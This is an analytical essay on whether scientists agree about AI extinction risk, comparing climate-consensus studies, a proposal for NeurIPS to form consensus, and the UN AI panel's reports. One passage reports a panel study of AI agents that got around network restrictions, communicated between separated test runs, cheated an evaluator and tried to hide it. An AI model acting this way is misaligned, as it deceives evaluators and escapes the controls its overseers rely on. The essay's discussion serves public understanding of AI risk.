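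In 2013 John Cook and colleagues examined a much larger set of 11,944 abstracts. They found that 66.4% took no position on whether people cause global warming, 32.6% endorsed the idea, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% were uncertain. The famous figure of 97% is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position. Critics complained that this leaves out two thirds of the abstracts. But Cook's team had also asked scientists to rate their own papers. By those ratings, only about a third of the papers took no position, and 97% of the rest endorsed human causation. Only 14% of the scientists they emailed replied, and a low response rate is also a weakness of the surveys of AI researchers.

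Applying the same method to AI could give a very misleading result. Imagine 10,000 abstracts on AI, of which 9,900 don't mention human extinction, 90 describe it as a serious danger and ten reject the idea. Leaving out the 9,900 gives a "90% consensus" based on 1% of the papers. Climate scientists often don't mention human causation because they take it for granted, much as biologists seldom state that evolution happened. Nobody can assume that researchers writing about image recognition leave out extinction for the same reason. The 90 papers might also repeat one argument about machines' goals, whereas climate papers report many separate measurements.

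Both climate counts measured agreement on the causes of warming. They don't show whether a scientist in the 97% expects warming to be manageable or disastrous.

### What AI researchers can borrow

The review of drafts, disclosure of interests, fixed vocabulary and record of dissent would all be useful in AI, and none of them requires a superintelligence to exist. Climate scientists could also check their predictions against the planet's temperature year after year, which AI researchers cannot do for superintelligence because nobody has observed one. Experiments on today's models are relevant, but researchers disagree about how far the results apply to much more capable systems.

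Outsiders also have trouble getting the data. A university can measure carbon dioxide without an oil company's permission, but 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector, according to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), and government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. Much of the public research appears first as preprints, which no journal has reviewed. The International AI Safety Report therefore doesn't require peer review. As Bommasani notes, its writers judge a source by its originality, its impact, and how open it is about its methods and limitations. This is sensible in a field that moves so quickly, but it makes the report depend more on who writes it.

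In 2007 Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues criticised the IPCC's search for consensus because it could push out extreme possibilities on which scientists hadn't agreed. That year the IPCC had projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because scientists understood it too poorly to agree on a figure. The problem could be worse in AI, where such a process would tend to omit human extinction. If an assessment reached firm conclusions about deepfakes and jobs but had nothing on extinction, readers couldn't infer that its authors thought extinction unlikely.

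### The proposal for NeurIPS

Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, defines scientific consensus as general agreement among a field's experts, based on rigorous evidence built up over time. In 2025 he wrote that no institution was forming such a consensus on AI policy. He thinks the International AI Safety Report, which he helped write, should keep collecting evidence while someone else forms the consensus.

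Bommasani's candidate is NeurIPS, one of the conferences whose authors AI Impacts surveys. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and its reputation might persuade researchers and politicians to trust the result. He proposes three low-cost trials: a standing working group, a special category for papers, and debates with a survey of opinion before and after. NeurIPS depends heavily on companies for funding and attendance, but he thinks its experience with conflicts of interest in peer review would help it cope.

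He also considers the objection that AI researchers are too divided. Some expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027, he writes, while others expect it to be an important but normal technology. He answers first that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached consensus only through sustained effort. His second answer is that people who disagree about fundamentals can still agree on other things, such as the need for better measurements and how to reduce their uncertainty. For example, researchers who disagree about how dangerous openly available models are largely accept that the right question is how much such models add to existing risk.

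The climate comparison is the weakest of these answers. Climate scientists worked toward consensus, but they also had evidence that the planet was still warming. Without it, more meetings might only have produced a compromise. The other two answers are convincing for the subjects Bommasani has in mind. His examples are which tests of AI models deserve trust and which models a law should cover, such as those trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Two researchers could agree on both and still disagree about whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

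### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly established its own AI panel in August 2025, after Bommasani wrote his proposal. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The panel's task is to assess published evidence and record where scientists agree and disagree. It may not prescribe policies or examine military uses. Not all of its members are AI scientists. Maria Ressa, who chairs it with Bengio, is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

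The panel wrote its *Preliminary Report* in three months and published it in July 2026. According to its disclaimer, the text represents "a broad consensus among its members", though members don't have to endorse every point. This is closer to a collective judgement than the disclaimer in the International AI Safety Report. The members found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. They also listed seven areas in which they couldn't yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs and biological weapons. Loss of control isn't on the list, but the seven are only examples, so the panel doesn't necessarily consider the matter settled.

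The UN report and the International AI Safety Report are not independent of each other. Bengio leads both, and at least two other members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. The UN report cites the safety report repeatedly. It also cites a 2015 paper by Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues for one statement that reliable methods of control remain underdeveloped. Counting the two reports and Soares as three independent sources would therefore count some of the evidence twice.

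The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its latest publication, a short study of the Hugging Face attack, on 21 September 2026. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes agents that got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No person directed the individual steps. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel explains that a more competent system may avoid mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge, but a system that is pursuing the wrong goal will pursue it more effectively as it gets better at planning.

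*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control broadly as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. This definition would include a brief loss of control in which nobody died. The study gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

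Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) soon criticized the study in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that it presents a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects ordinary corporate liability. They also object to the choice of this incident and to the panel's lack of transparency. The press release concedes that the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, but it calls the agents' own goals the more serious concern. Both explanations could be correct, because better security might have stopped the agents without changing what they were trying to do. Tucker and colleagues disagree with the panel mainly about who should fix the problem.

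Panel members also differ in how they talk about the danger. In July, a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quoted Ressa warning of risks "to our species". In September, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, she complained that people had long described AI risk as either existential or unimportant. Joelle Barral, a panel member who works for Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can "plausibly" extrapolate from that knowledge, and said experts still disagree about the extrapolations. The panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027.

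### Four propositions that need separate answers

Someone who says that scientists agree about superintelligence might mean that it is possible, that it is near, that present methods couldn't control it, or that human extinction would follow. Most researchers could accept each of these claims without anyone accepting all four. This would happen if researchers were split into four equal groups, each doubting a different claim, because three quarters of them would then accept any given claim. Similarly, someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones are true, gives all four together a chance of only 41%.

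Neither body has established that superintelligence is possible. The UN panel mentions the word only in a list of meanings that "AI" has had, though it does consider systems that might eventually outsmart people. Many researchers presumably regard the possibility as obvious, since human brains show that matter can be intelligent and nothing suggests that they are the upper limit. This argument is reasonable, but an assessment that takes it for granted doesn't show how many experts accept it.

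Both reports agree that AI has improved quickly. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continues, AI agents will soon finish work that takes a programmer days or weeks. But such agents could still be far from outperforming people in nearly all cognitive domains. The panel places self-improving agents in the "long-term" without giving a date, and the International AI Safety Report treats a slowdown before 2030 as plausible.

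The third proposition has the most support, if it means that nobody has shown that present methods would control a superintelligence. The UN panel calls keeping increasingly capable agents under control an unsolved problem. Even LeCun's old objection to the pause letter is compatible with this, because he argued that nobody could make human-level AI safe before there was a design for it. Neither report makes the stronger claim that present methods would certainly fail. Developers may have better methods by the time anybody builds a superintelligence.

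Neither body has found that extinction would follow. The UN panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but its first examples are of people misusing AI for fraud, cyberattacks and biotechnology. Showing that a loss of control would kill everyone would require evidence about what an uncontrolled system would try to do, whether it could succeed and whether people could stop it in time. For a superintelligence, any answer to these questions is still what Bengio calls extrapolation.
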